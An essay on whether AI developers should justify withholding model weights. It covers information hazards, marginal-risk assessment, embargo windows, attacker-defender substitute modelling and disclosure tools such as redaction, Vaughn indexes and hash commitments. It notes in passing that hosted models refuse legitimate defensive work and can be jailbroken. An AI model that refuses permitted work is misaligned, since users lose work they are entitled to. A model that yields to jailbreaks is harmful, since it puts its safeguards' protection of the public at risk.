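The most serious objection to a duty to explain comes from the study of information hazards. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an attention hazard as a risk created merely by drawing attention to potent ideas or data, even when they are "already 'known'". An attacker has to search among countless ways to do harm, and pointing to the few that experts fear most shortens the search. When well-informed developers explain why they withheld weights, they name dangers they take seriously, so requiring them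 to publish their reasons would give attackers a list of promising methods.

This problem arose in the forum post about biological weapons, which acknowledges in a footnote that the discussion might itself make AI-enabled terrorism more salient. The writer published anyway, but said the choice wasn't totally obvious.

Attackers learn more from a statement of reasons when it is specific and surprising. They already know that AI companies worry about viruses and software flaws, because the companies test for both and publish system cards about them. Repeating these worries would draw little new attention, but naming an unfamiliar laboratory technique would draw a good deal. Bostrom also notes that proof that something is possible can itself be valuable guidance, as it was with the nuclear bomb. So if a model does something that experts thought impossible, its developer has good reason to tell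 a government first and delay the public explanation.

Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. This matters most for developers that normally publish their weights. If DeepSeek suddenly kept one model's weights private without comment, people would wonder what the model could do. OpenAI usually withholds weights, so doing it again would attract little notice, and a compulsory explanation would reveal more than silence. The objection justifies exceptions and limits on detail, particularly for companies that are usually closed, but not silence about every case.

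### Does anyone have a right to the weights?

One argument against requiring an explanation is that a company owes people a reason for refusing them something only if they had a claim to it. Nobody has a claim to weights that a company paid to create, so on this view nobody can demand its reasons for withholding them. The law protects trade secrets on much the same understanding. Companies seldom state this argument, but they act on it whenever they keep a model private without comment.

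The premise that only people with a claim to something can ask for reasons is weak. American law already recognises an exception in medicine. Nobody can force a manufacturer to keep making a drug, but the maker of a life-saving drug must tell the Food and Drug Administration before it stops, and must say why. Although patients have no right to the drug, they have a strong interest in knowing what is happening to it, and the regulator needs time to respond.

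The argument still works against a broad duty to justify withholding weights. Most models are neither dangerous nor irreplaceable, and a company that keeps one of these private to make money owes no one an explanation. The duty can arise only because the model is dangerous or because the company cites danger as its reason.

### The burden on small laboratories

Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the workshop recorded by the National Academies that managed access to biological tools would "cost a lot of money" that independent academics and small startups do not have. She was speaking about running access schemes, and writing a statement that explains why weights are withheld costs much less. But a useful statement must be based on some testing, and Hanke and colleagues note that biology has no standard framework for reducing the risks of its models. A small laboratory would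 have to work out for itself what to measure.

A careless rule could waste a lot of effort. If developers had to justify every case of withholding, they would have to write roughly 900 statements for the biological models in Epoch AI's survey alone, nearly all about models that worry nobody.

This is a reason to limit the duty to risky models. Yassif herself thought most computational tools in biology do not present high risks, and she wanted governments to help pay for the frameworks that the high-risk ones need. With a standard set of questions and some outside help with testing, a laboratory with a risky model would have much less to do alone.

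### Empty formulas

Lawyers and press officers write most corporate disclosures, and a company that has to give a reason can give one that fits any model. DeepMind's single sentence about AlphaMissense mentioned potentially unsafe applications but identified none. The public would learn nothing from more sentences like this, and they might do harm by making commercial decisions look responsible. This is part of what Trump and colleagues fear when they describe private gatekeeping "dressed in the language of safety".

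This prediction is sound if developers only have to give "reasons". It is weaker if they have to answer particular questions, such as which ability caused concern and what the test results were, because readers can see when a company has left an answer blank. Even a vague statement has some value where the law penalises misleading ones, as it does in California.

### A duty that favours the irreversible choice

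A duty to explain could also make the world more dangerous. If a developer has to justify withholding weights but can publish them without explanation, then publishing, which nobody can undo, becomes the easier choice.

In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentator complains that licensing and liability rules discourage open development, because closed developers control their models and can comply more easily. If this is right, a duty to justify withholding weights should push developers towards release.

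Having to justify withholding weights would push some developers toward release more than others. Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026, would not give away its main product to avoid writing a few pages. But a university group might well upload its weights to avoid a form and a round of questions, and so might a company that publishes by habit and earns little from secrecy. For these developers, the choice between releasing and withholding is close, and some of them build important models.

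The scrutiny that follows a statement is also a bigger burden than writing it. A company that says its model could help someone make a pathogen invites questions from journalists, regulators and perhaps plaintiffs' lawyers, while one that quietly publishes a similar model makes no such admission. Worse, if the duty began only when a developer discovered a danger, developers could most easily avoid it by not looking for dangers.

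Requiring reasons for either decision would remove most of this bias:

| Who has to give reasons | Easiest course for a developer that is unsure | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who withhold | Publish the weights, or avoid testing | Why some models are private, but not why others seemed safe to publish |
| Only those who publish | Keep the weights private | Why some models seemed safe, but not whether the others are dangerous |
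| Both | Neither, as far as paperwork goes | The grounds for each decision, which they can compare |

People who disagree about open weights have proposed parts of this. The commentator in AI Frontiers, who wants frontier models open by default, accepts that governments could, if necessary, require developers to obtain outside evaluations and "document a considered release decision". Amodei wants the same tests for open and closed models. The forum post's author thought that publishing some dangerous weights might do more good than harm, but called doing so "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial third party made the decision.

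A rule that covers both publishing and withholding weights must specify when the duty to explain withholding begins, because a company can withhold a model just by leaving it on its servers and may never formally decide to do so. Requiring a statement about every exploratory model, like Anthropic's Model 2, would be pointless. The duty could begin when a model passes a capability threshold and the developer either offers it to anyone outside the company or has used it internally for some fixed period. An outside body would have to set the threshold, or developers could still avoid the duty by not testing their models.

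Developers can be required to give reasons for both publishing and withholding weights without having to meet the same standard of proof for both. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web publishing system Drupal and firmly supports open weights, writes in *Responsibility follows control* that the strongest argument for restricting a release is that it can't be undone. A developer that publishes weights should therefore have to consider what would happen if its tests had missed something. A developer that wrongly withholds them can still release them later, so weaker evidence can justify withholding for a while.

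Some harms from withholding are permanent too. If criminals break into a hospital's systems while it lacks a defensive tool, releasing the weights a year later does not undo the loss. Commey also allows for one-time losses under restricted access, such as those from a breach of the provider's own systems. Each of the four release policies in the model, from controlled access to almost unrestricted weights, is best under some assumptions, so a general rule about which choice is safer cannot replace an account of the particular case.

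### Open or closed by default?

When evidence is missing, people in this debate disagree about whether developers should have to justify withholding weights or publishing them. Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the National Academies workshop that his field should practise "open science by default", with controlled access only for very specific needs. Under that approach, a developer would publish weights unless it could state a reason to withhold them. DeepSeek, which built its reputation on open weights, has a new policy that takes the opposite approach for models at the global frontier, requiring the company to document a margin of safety before it publishes their weights. It has not yet withheld any weights under this policy.

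A default of openness has worked well in biology, where Gitter credits openness with some of the rapid progress in AI tools. It also suits a field in which most models do one narrow thing that experts understand. But Gitter doesn't treat it as absolute, and thinks scientists might sometimes do better not to begin a project. He wants them to consider this long before they have anything to share.

The open default has a serious weakness for general-purpose models at the frontier. Nobody has much experience with a model more capable than any before it, so the most convincing evidence of harm would probably arrive after release. Yet the commentator in AI Frontiers wants restrictions only where the evidence of unacceptable risk meets a minimum level of confidence. Buytaert sets a similarly high bar, arguing that a government should block publication only if it has clear evidence that release would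 make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed that line, though he expected one to.

Withholding weights by default fails differently. Nobody can prove that a model is safe against every use, so a developer that demands proof may never release the weights, and one that profits from secrecy has little reason to gather the evidence. The restriction then continues out of habit. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* adds that restricting a popular model can prompt people to build unofficial versions with less oversight. AlphaFold 3 is a partial example, since others soon reproduced it, but those copies came from respectable universities.

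The sensible default therefore depends on the model. Releasing the weights is a reasonable default for narrow tools with well-understood uses, and withholding them is reasonable for models more capable than any available to download. The developer that departs from the default should have the most to explain, and for a frontier model that would usually be the developer that publishes the weights.

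### Who should have to explain the most?

The best reason to demand a fuller explanation from a developer is that its model is dangerous. Trump and colleagues argue that a restriction should be triggered by a tested function, such as the ability to get around a safeguard, because a model's name or a press release is too blunt a trigger. The same test could determine how detailed the developer's explanation must be. A developer would not have to explain withholding a harmless model, but would have to give a detailed account if the model could contribute to mass deaths.

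A developer's size is a poorer guide to whether it should have to explain. Amodei favours exempting companies with small revenues or training budgets, which partly answers the complaint about regulatory capture. In a related point, Kahn notes that big restaurant chains probably find safety rules easier to follow, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. But a small laboratory can build a risky biology model on a modest budget, and an exemption based on money would let it withhold the weights without explaining why. It makes more sense for the duty to explain to depend on how dangerous the model is, and for the developer's size to affect how much testing and outside review it must pay for.

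Public funding strengthens the claim to an explanation, since taxpayers who financed a model have a stronger interest in it than bystanders do. It also offers a practical way to enforce a duty to explain. Gitter told the workshop that many developers of biological tools don't care about journal publication and just post their models online, so editors never get a chance to ask questions, but funders do. Under the Bio Funders Compact, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative launched in 2024, funders agree to consider biosecurity before they award money. They could ask at that stage what the applicant would withhold and why, and ask again when the project ends.

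Earlier promises matter because other people act on them. By August 2025, developers had shared about 140,000 models derived from Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers. Many of them presumably chose Llama because they expected Meta to keep publishing weights. Meta therefore owed them a fuller explanation for keeping Muse Spark's weights private than an always-closed company would have owed its customers. The forum post's author applies the same principle to promises of caution, and would accept a company substantially weakening its commitments on dangerous weights only if it first made a clear public case that discussed the real downsides.

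Companies might respond to a duty to explain by promising less, which would be a loss if it discouraged firm commitments to safety. But a company could still abandon a promise that had become unwise if it explained what had changed.

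## What must an explanation say for outsiders to test it?

Outsiders can test an explanation only if some part of it could turn out to be wrong. Almost any capable model could be misused, so no evidence could count against a company that gives "possible misuse" as its reason for withholding weights. If the company instead says its model finds browser flaws that no downloadable model can find, rivals can check that claim, which may stop being true within a year.

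Researchers have already worked out most parts of a testable explanation, though mainly to help developers decide whether to release a model. A developer can use the same parts to explain its decision afterward.

### Naming the capability

A developer should first describe what the model can do. For biology, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, took the kinds of experiment that US policy already singled out for risk assessment and considered how AI might make each one easier. Nine of their categories cover work on pathogens and toxins in general, such as changing which species a virus can infect. Another four cover abilities that could help someone cause a pandemic, and the researchers want developers to test for these first. In May 2025 they thought scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of their examples, the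 design of virus variants that evade immunity.

They advise against defining danger by a list of named pathogens. Biologists can now move useful parts from one organism to another, so a list misses new threats and can make people feel safer than they are. A developer that cites an entry from a published list of capabilities also tells attackers little they couldn't already read.

Readers also need to know how strong the ability was and how strong it had to be for the developer to withhold the weights. Pannu and colleagues want developers to set thresholds in advance and tie each one to an action. Otherwise a company can decide what counts as dangerous after seeing its results. They describe an earlier Anthropic threshold, which a model crossed if it improved accuracy on a set of bioweapons questions by 25% compared with using Google alone. Outsiders knew the threshold but not the exact questions,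 which Anthropic did not publish.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Their paper, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It argues that a developer should act at a lower level of capability when it plans to publish the weights, because it cannot add protections afterwards. DeepSeek's policy, published a month later, is an early attempt to set such thresholds. On this view, a company can sell access to a model and still call its weights too dangerous to publish without contradicting itself, but it has to state its threshold for each kind of release.

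### Compared with what?

A dangerous ability is a weak reason for withholding weights if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, which they based on threat modelling in computer security. The analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and:

1. identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
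2. describes how much of this harm already happens without open models;
3. describes the existing defences;
4. gives evidence of what open models would add;
5. asks how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. states the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six didn't show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. For instance, the accurate information a language model gives about a pandemic virus may also be available to anyone on the internet.

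The estimated harm from releasing a model's weights depends on what release is compared with. A developer that keeps a model entirely private should compare release with the tools people already have. A developer that sells hosted use should also compare release with its existing service, which criminals can use too. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safer, and want analysts to examine how well the host's safeguards work. If users can easily jailbreak the hosted model, keeping its weights private prevents less harm than the company may suggest.

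The comparison also goes out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at this with open models, and they assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. Two years later, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders that advantage. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated the evidence and assumptions behind their judgement, readers can see which parts to check again.

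Hanke and colleagues also ask whether the developer trained its model on sensitive data that nobody else has. If it did, others can't easily build an equivalent, so publishing the weights would add more risk than if the data were public. A biologist can usually answer this question without revealing anything dangerous.

Developers can make such comparisons, at least against models already available, as Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss. But a developer can't base the decision on marginal risk alone. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the risks or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It also can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

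### What people lose

Hanke and colleagues propose weighing the risks and benefits of biological models, ideally before anyone trains them. A review would begin if the developer could reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern, or planned to train it on sensitive data. Data would count as sensitive if it ranked above the lowest of five proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, which rank datasets by how far they could enable misuse. Reviewers would score the risks and the benefits, combine the scores, and recommend safeguards in proportion. Hanke and colleagues expect this to affect only a small fraction of biological models.

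The risk score would rise with the number and severity of the dangerous abilities, the likelihood that the model will have them, the range of pathogens they apply to, and how open the developer plans to make the model. To assess the benefits, reviewers would ask which treatments, vaccines or diagnostic tests the model might improve, how soon, and by how much compared with existing methods. They would also ask whether a less dangerous approach could achieve the same thing. Hanke and colleagues adapted these questions from a RAND proposal for laboratory research because they found no method for assessing the benefits of biological AI models.

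To explain why it withholds weights, a developer should say who loses the model's benefits, how much they lose, and what they can use in the meantime. For AlphaMissense, DeepMind could have said that doctors had its public predictions, while researchers studying other species would have to use another model.

A developer should report the risks and benefits separately, even if its reviewers combined them into one score. A reader who sees only the total can't tell whether the reviewers found a grave danger or very little benefit. Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that even experts apply terms such as "reasonably anticipated" differently, and suggest at least two independent reviewers for each case. If those reviewers disagreed, the public should hear about it, as it did when the bird flu board split.

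They also recommend "if-then" commitments, in which a developer says beforehand what it will do if a test gives a certain result. In their example, the developer promises to offer a model only through managed access if the model can predict successful variants of viruses that were not in its training data. Outsiders can then compare the promise with what the developer later does. Such a promise also makes it harder for a company to decide on commercial grounds and then invent a safety reason.

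### A restriction that can end

Trump and colleagues want every embargo window to open with a written account of what triggered it and what conditions would end it. Under their proposal, a developer may keep a sensitive capability private during the window, but must give independent auditors and defenders enough evidence to judge whether the restriction is helping them prepare. Afterwards, the developer must tell the public what changed.

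In the opening account, the developer should also name the groups of evaluators it has invited and say who can decide whether the conditions are met. Those conditions should be events outsiders can observe, such as a completed audit, an update to DNA screening, or a validated diagnostic test. Trump and colleagues are sceptical of fixed periods. They think the 30 days of government access in the White House's June 2026 order are useful for software but a poor measure of whether biologists are ready.

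They think a pause is worth having only if people use it to fix something. So the developer's final account should show which defences improved, which new risks appeared, who checked the results, and why the developer changed or kept its terms of access. Readers could then compare this account with the first one. If a company said in March that it was waiting for better DNA screening, but no screening company had received access to the model by September, readers would know that the company had not acted on its stated reason.

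Who gets access also matters. Glasswing relied on selected partners with large security teams, but expertise in biology is spread across hospitals, universities, public health laboratories and DNA companies in many countries. An embargo that gave access only to a few firms and government bodies would miss much of that expertise. A developer should therefore publish its rules for choosing defenders as well as how many it chose.

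Trump and colleagues do not say who should have the authority to end an embargo window, and they want to pilot the system on defined problems before anyone formalises it. Their proposal also fits temporary restrictions better than permanent ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have no evident plan to publish the weights of their leading models, so for them a window would usually end with hosted use. Such a company should say whether any improvement in defences would lead it to publish the weights. If none would, readers can infer that the danger it named is not its only reason for withholding them.

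### Whom does withholding delay?

A developer who claims that withholding weights "gives defenders time" also needs to specify how much time, and compared with whom. Commey's model offers a way to work this out by comparing how fast attackers and defenders find substitutes for the withheld weights. At its baseline rates, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of ordinary defenders would still lack a substitute after a year. Immediate publication would have given those attackers and defenders something they otherwise still lacked at that point.

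By these figures, release would help more defenders than sophisticated attackers, which seems to favour it. But it would also help nearly all casual attackers, and if many of them could do serious harm, that harm might outweigh all the defenders' gains.

The comparison also assumes that a model is equally useful to attackers and defenders. Commey's baseline makes it somewhat more useful to attackers (1.10 against 0.95). Multiplying these values by the shares above gives a gain of about 0.43 for sophisticated attackers and 0.47 for defenders, so the defenders' lead nearly disappears. Attackers would gain more than defenders if the model were over about 28% more useful for attack than for defence. The result also reverses in one of Commey's examples, where defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers do, so release adds access for 82% of attackers but only 22% of defenders.

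A developer might try to improve these odds by giving the model to chosen defenders before publishing it. This helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose the defenders complete their work at a constant rate *μ*, attackers find a substitute at rate *λ*, and the window lasts *τ* years. For each moment in the window, one multiplies the chance that the defenders finish just then by the chance that attackers still have nothing. Adding these up over the whole window gives

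*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

If the deployment rate is 2 a year, defenders need six months on average. With a six-month window and attackers at Commey's baseline rate of 0.95 a year, the first factor is 2/2.95, or 0.68, and the second is 1 − *e*^(−1.475), or 0.77. The chance of success is about 52%. There is a 25% chance that attackers find a substitute first, and a 23% chance that the window closes before either side finishes.

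| Deployment rate | Length of window | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 a year | 6 months | 52% |
| 2 a year | 12 months | 64% |
| 2 a year | No limit | 68% |
| 4 a year | 6 months | 74% |

Doubling the defenders' speed therefore helps more than doubling the window, or even than keeping the weights private forever. At Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5, a six-month window gives about 60%. If defenders are slow (a rate of 0.5) and attackers are fast (a rate of 4), a full year gives only 11%. A company that announces a long embargo but doesn't report how quickly its partners are deploying fixes has left out the more important number.

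### What the calculation leaves out

All these percentages rest on simplifying assumptions. Commey holds each rate constant and treats the groups as independent, though a single foreign release could supply attackers and defenders on the same day. He also assumes that people have either an adequate substitute or nothing, that the developer keeps to its announced plan, and that everyone can use published weights immediately. The formula for the window covers one representative deployment and ignores faulty fixes and leaks from the chosen defenders.

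The assumption about immediate use matters for the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, which few hospitals or petty criminals own. Tse and colleagues argue that such requirements concentrate the risk from frontier open-weight models among well-resourced attackers. A smaller share of casual attackers may therefore gain from very large models, although some people could rent a copy from a hosting company. The company might be able to watch for misuse.

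To compare whole policies, Commey adds assumed values for the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and how bad an irreversible mistake would be. Under his baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give chosen defenders the model about 1.7 years before publishing it, but immediate publication with default safeguards is nearly as good. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44%, giving defenders the model first in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and publication with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not the probabilities that each policy is right, because they depend on the range of assumptions he tried. Controlled access was best in 32% of combinations when he widened the range and 8% when he narrowed it.

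There is still little evidence about substitutes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones has narrowed considerably. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag in cyber capability at six to ten months; its more recent estimate is four to seven months. But Commey cautions that the time between two releases is different from the time a particular attacker needs to get a substitute and put it to use. The time between releases can therefore suggest a plausible rate but can't confirm it.

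### The contents of a statement of reasons

From these proposals, and from the cases in which outsiders could not tell safety from commerce, a useful statement of reasons would contain:

1. **The decision:** what the developer is withholding, from whom, and what access remains.
2. **The capability of concern:** what the model can do, and which kind of attacker the developer is worried about.
3. **The tests:** what the developer measured, the threshold it had set beforehand, and who checked the result.
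4. **The marginal risk:** how the model compares with tools people can already get, including the developer's own hosted service.
5. **The cost:** who loses by the restriction, and what they can use instead.
6. **The delay:** which attackers and defenders the restriction slows down, and by roughly how long.
7. **The end:** what would change the decision, who decides, and the date of the next review.
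8. **Other motives:** whether the developer would keep the weights private even if the model were harmless.

A developer can supply the first, seventh and eighth items from its own records and plans. For the seventh, Commey suggests events that should reopen a decision, including new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, and a failure to deploy promised defences. Outsiders can watch for most of these events themselves.

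The tests and the comparison are feasible for many language models but much harder for biological ones. Pannu and colleagues note that evaluators can question a language model in words, but most existing methods don't suit a model that produces genetic sequences. Laboratory tests of dangerous designs could cause an accident, so researchers are looking for harmless substitutes.

The drawbacks of withholding weights and the delay it causes can rarely be measured today. Commey lists quantities that nobody has yet measured, including how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes, how long defenders need to turn access into working protection, and how many casual attackers a public release would add. Nobody knows how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, although this happened to Hugging Face in July.

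For these items a developer should give its best estimate, say that it is an estimate, and explain its basis. Even a guess can be useful if it specifies a timeframe. If a company says it expects attackers to have an equivalent model within a year, outsiders can check a year later whether anyone has published one.

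## How can reasons be given and checked without revealing the dangerous details?

A developer can publish most of a statement of reasons without helping an attacker. It can safely say what it is withholding, who made the decision and whether the decision also protects revenue. The risky parts are usually the description of the capability and the test results. For those parts, the developer can choose among several forms of explanation, which differ in how much they reveal and who can check them.

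### Naming only the category of danger

The simplest way to give a reason is to name only a category of risk, such as "biological misuse" or "cyberattack". The public learns roughly what the developer fears, and attackers learn almost nothing. But nobody outside the company can check the claim, because the developer hasn't said what the model did or how it compares with other models.

In the first days after a discovery, a developer may still be able to safely publish only a category. The developer can make that statement more useful by adding a date for a fuller account, much as Project Zero names an affected product and a deadline before it describes the flaw. Readers can then tell if the account is late.

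### Marking what is missing

A developer can also publish its full report with the dangerous passages blacked out and a reason given for each redaction, as California's SB 53 requires for the documents it covers. Readers can then follow the rest of the argument and see where passages were removed.

Readers of a redacted document can't tell whether the stated reasons are honest, but someone who has read the full text can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of a safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues want to make such reviews routine. A company would publish a summary of an audit, the auditor would attest that the summary was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about what to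 remove.

Redaction fails when readers can work out the missing words from the text around them. The experts who met in Geneva in 2012 thought that skilled virologists could do this with the bird flu papers. Before publishing, a developer could ask a specialist who has not seen the full report to try to fill the gaps. Redaction also fails, probably more often, when a cautious lawyer removes so much that the remaining text no longer supports the conclusion.

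### Listing each item withheld

American courts have dealt with a similar problem for fifty years. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), people can sue a federal agency that refuses their request for records, but they can't easily argue that the agency was wrong to withhold records they haven't seen. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court required agencies to produce an index that matches each withheld passage to a specific legal exemption and a justification. LLRX's *FOIA Facts* (2003) reports that this "Vaughn index" became standard in almost all such cases. According to FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices*, it lets a court decide "without actually viewing the documents themselves".

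According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Vaughn index*, an index of documents withheld in full or in part may give each one's date, author, subject and length, the number of pages released, and the exemption and justification for withholding the rest. A developer could publish something similar for a withheld model. One entry might read: "Virology test results, June 2026, 12 pages. Withheld because they show which laboratory steps the model can help with. Two outside reviewers have read them." Another might list the recipe for the training data, withheld as a trade secret. Readers would learn whether the company had run any tests, how much evidence it had, and how much of the secrecy was commercial.

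Courts reject vague indexes. The Department of Justice's *Vaughn Index* summarises a 2012 case in which a judge found that the Federal Communications Commission had relied on "conclusory assertions" and had not shown that it had released everything it could separate from the secret parts. In 2020 the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that seven affidavits the Justice Department had submitted in place of an index mostly did not describe the withheld material in enough detail. A developer would be open to the same objections if it wrote "safety" beside every entry or withheld a 50-page report because two pages were dangerous.

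An agency can win a Freedom of Information Act case without showing the judge the documents it withheld. The Department of Justice explains in its guide to the act that a court may rule on the agency's declarations alone if they are clear, specific and reasonably detailed. Otherwise the judge can read the documents in private, but LLRX points out that the person suing then can't challenge reasons they never see. Confidential reports from AI developers to regulators have the same weakness.

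The Vaughn index works because a judge can reject it, and nobody has that power over an AI company's list. Even under FOIA, requesters aren't entitled to an index until they sue. The entries can also leak information, since a document's title may name the technique the developer wants to hide, and an author's name may make a scientist a target. A developer would have to describe some documents in general terms and leave out authors' names.

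### Refusing to confirm or deny

Sometimes admitting that a secret exists would reveal it. In the 1970s the CIA used a ship called the *Glomar Explorer* to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi requested records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any, which lawyers now call a Glomar response. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), an appeals court held that the agency first had to explain publicly, in as much detail as possible, why it could not answer.

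An AI developer could respond the same way if a journalist asked whether it had withheld a model because of a particular ability. The public would learn nothing about the model, and no outsider could check the answer. The response protects the secret only if the company gives it every time, including when the true answer is no. If a company denies nine rumours and refuses to comment on the tenth, it has more or less confirmed the tenth. Most AI developers would struggle to be that consistent, because they publish system cards that describe their models' abilities.

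A Glomar response is easiest to defend when a model has done something experts thought impossible, because even denials in other cases would help attackers narrow their search. The developer could still follow the rule in *Phillippi* by explaining why it doesn't answer questions of that kind, which government body it has told, and when it will reconsider.

### Publishing scores but not questions

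Developers can publish a model's aggregate test results while keeping the questions and answers secret. Anyone who has the questions and can use the model can check the score. But an average can hide important differences. Suppose a test has ten questions on each of five stages of making a toxin, and a model answers 30 of the 50 correctly. It might have got six right at every stage, or all ten right at three stages and none at the other two. The difference could matter a lot to an attacker who needs help with only one stage.

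A developer can also run many tests and report only the one that supports its decision. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results.

Anthropic's public dashboard of software flaws shows what readers can and can't learn from totals. Its Claude models, including Mythos Preview, found the flaws in open-source software. When the dashboard opened in May 2026, it listed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws and confirmed 94.2% as real.

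The share of real flaws may not be 94% across everything Claude finds, because the firms had reviewed only about one in six of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic gives them the most serious ones first. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of the reported flaws, or 63%, directly to maintainers without the firms' review. Anthropic explains all of this on the dashboard, so outsiders can interpret the percentage correctly.

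Outsiders can also use the totals to check Anthropic's claim, made when it withheld Mythos Preview in April, that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. Human reviewers had examined 198 reports at that point. By November, the outside firms had rated 1,411 flaws as high or critical, including those found by other Claude models. These ratings, from firms that Anthropic hired, substantially support the claim but don't yet confirm "thousands".

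### Committing to a document before revealing it

A developer can write down its full reasons now and promise to publish them on a fixed later date. Until then, the public knows only that the document exists and when they can read it. The developer might miss the date, or rewrite the document to fit later events. If it publishes a cryptographic hash of the document when it makes the promise, readers can later check that the text hasn't changed.

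A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. The same file always produces the same digest, while changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a digest to the file. To commit to a document, a developer takes five steps:

1. It writes the secret document, *D*, which might contain its test results and the threshold it set.
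2. It generates a long random value, *r*, for example 256 bits.
3. It joins the two and computes the digest, *h* = *H*(*r* ‖ *D*), where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by".
4. It publishes *h* somewhere that it cannot later edit, and keeps *r* and *D* secret.
5. On the promised date it publishes *r* and *D*. Anyone can compute the digest again and compare it with *h*.

The random value *r* stops outsiders from finding the document by trial and error. Suppose *D* is a standard sentence giving a score out of 50. Without *r*, an outsider could compute the digest of each of the 51 possible sentences and see which one matched. With *r*, they would have to try up to 2^256 random values for each sentence.

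To cheat, the developer would have to prepare two documents with the same digest. Finding such a pair would take about 2^256 attempts with SHA-3-512, a standard hash function, and about 2^112 with SHA-3-224, which produces a shorter digest. Both are far beyond any existing computer.

If the digests match, the developer has proved that the document existed, unchanged, when it published *h*, but not that the contents are true, because it could have committed to invented test results. It could also commit to two contradictory accounts and later reveal only the convenient one. Outsiders therefore need a complete list of the developer's commitments and an explanation of any that it never opens.

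### Anthropic's commitments for Mythos Preview

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it published hash commitments. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave SHA-3-224 digests of reports and attack programs for unpatched flaws in web browsers, operating systems and other software. They promised to replace each digest with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They also acknowledged that a digest proves nothing about a file's contents, which "could be empty".

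In mid-July, Anthropic's post still had digests where the browser and operating-system documents would go. This did not break the promise, since the researchers described about a month of work before April 7 and the earliest deadline would therefore have been around July 20.

The dashboard extends the method to a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by November 2. At first an entry shows only a digest and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has reported the flaw to the software's maintainers. It names the project and the type of flaw when the time allowed for a fix runs out, and usually publishes the document so readers can check it against the digest.

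Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each document, including a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it, but no random value. Leaving one out matters little for a long technical report, which nobody could guess word for word, but it would be unsafe for a one-line test result.

The dates are weaker evidence, because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and acknowledges that it can be earlier than when it computed or first listed the digest. Outsiders can therefore be sure only that a document existed by the time someone outside the company first saw its digest. Anthropic never removes a digest, but it can withdraw an entry before revealing the flaw. Readers then see only the digest and date, and can't tell whether the company withdrew the entry because it was mistaken or because it was embarrassing.

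In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity reported in June that ten flaws had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication and that 168 more would reach it within a month. Garrity could find the late disclosures only because Anthropic had published a deadline and dated its entries. Anthropic's policy also seemed contradictory, because in one place Anthropic promised details as soon as a patch came out and in another it promised them 45 days later. A flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had already publicised was missing from the ledger, though it was on the dashboard by November. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but other people could check these points.

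Anthropic's commitments covered software flaws, not its reasons for withholding the model. A developer could commit to its reasons on the day it decides to withhold a model. But a method for making a toxin, unlike a patched software flaw, may never be safe to publish. The developer should therefore make a separate commitment for each part of its account. At the scheduled time, it could reveal the threshold, the scores and any internal disagreement while keeping the method secret.

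It could also give the method and its random value to an auditor, who would confirm that they match the public digest. The public would then know that the auditor had read the same document the developer held when it made the decision, even if nobody else reads it.

### Reviewers who publish only their conclusion

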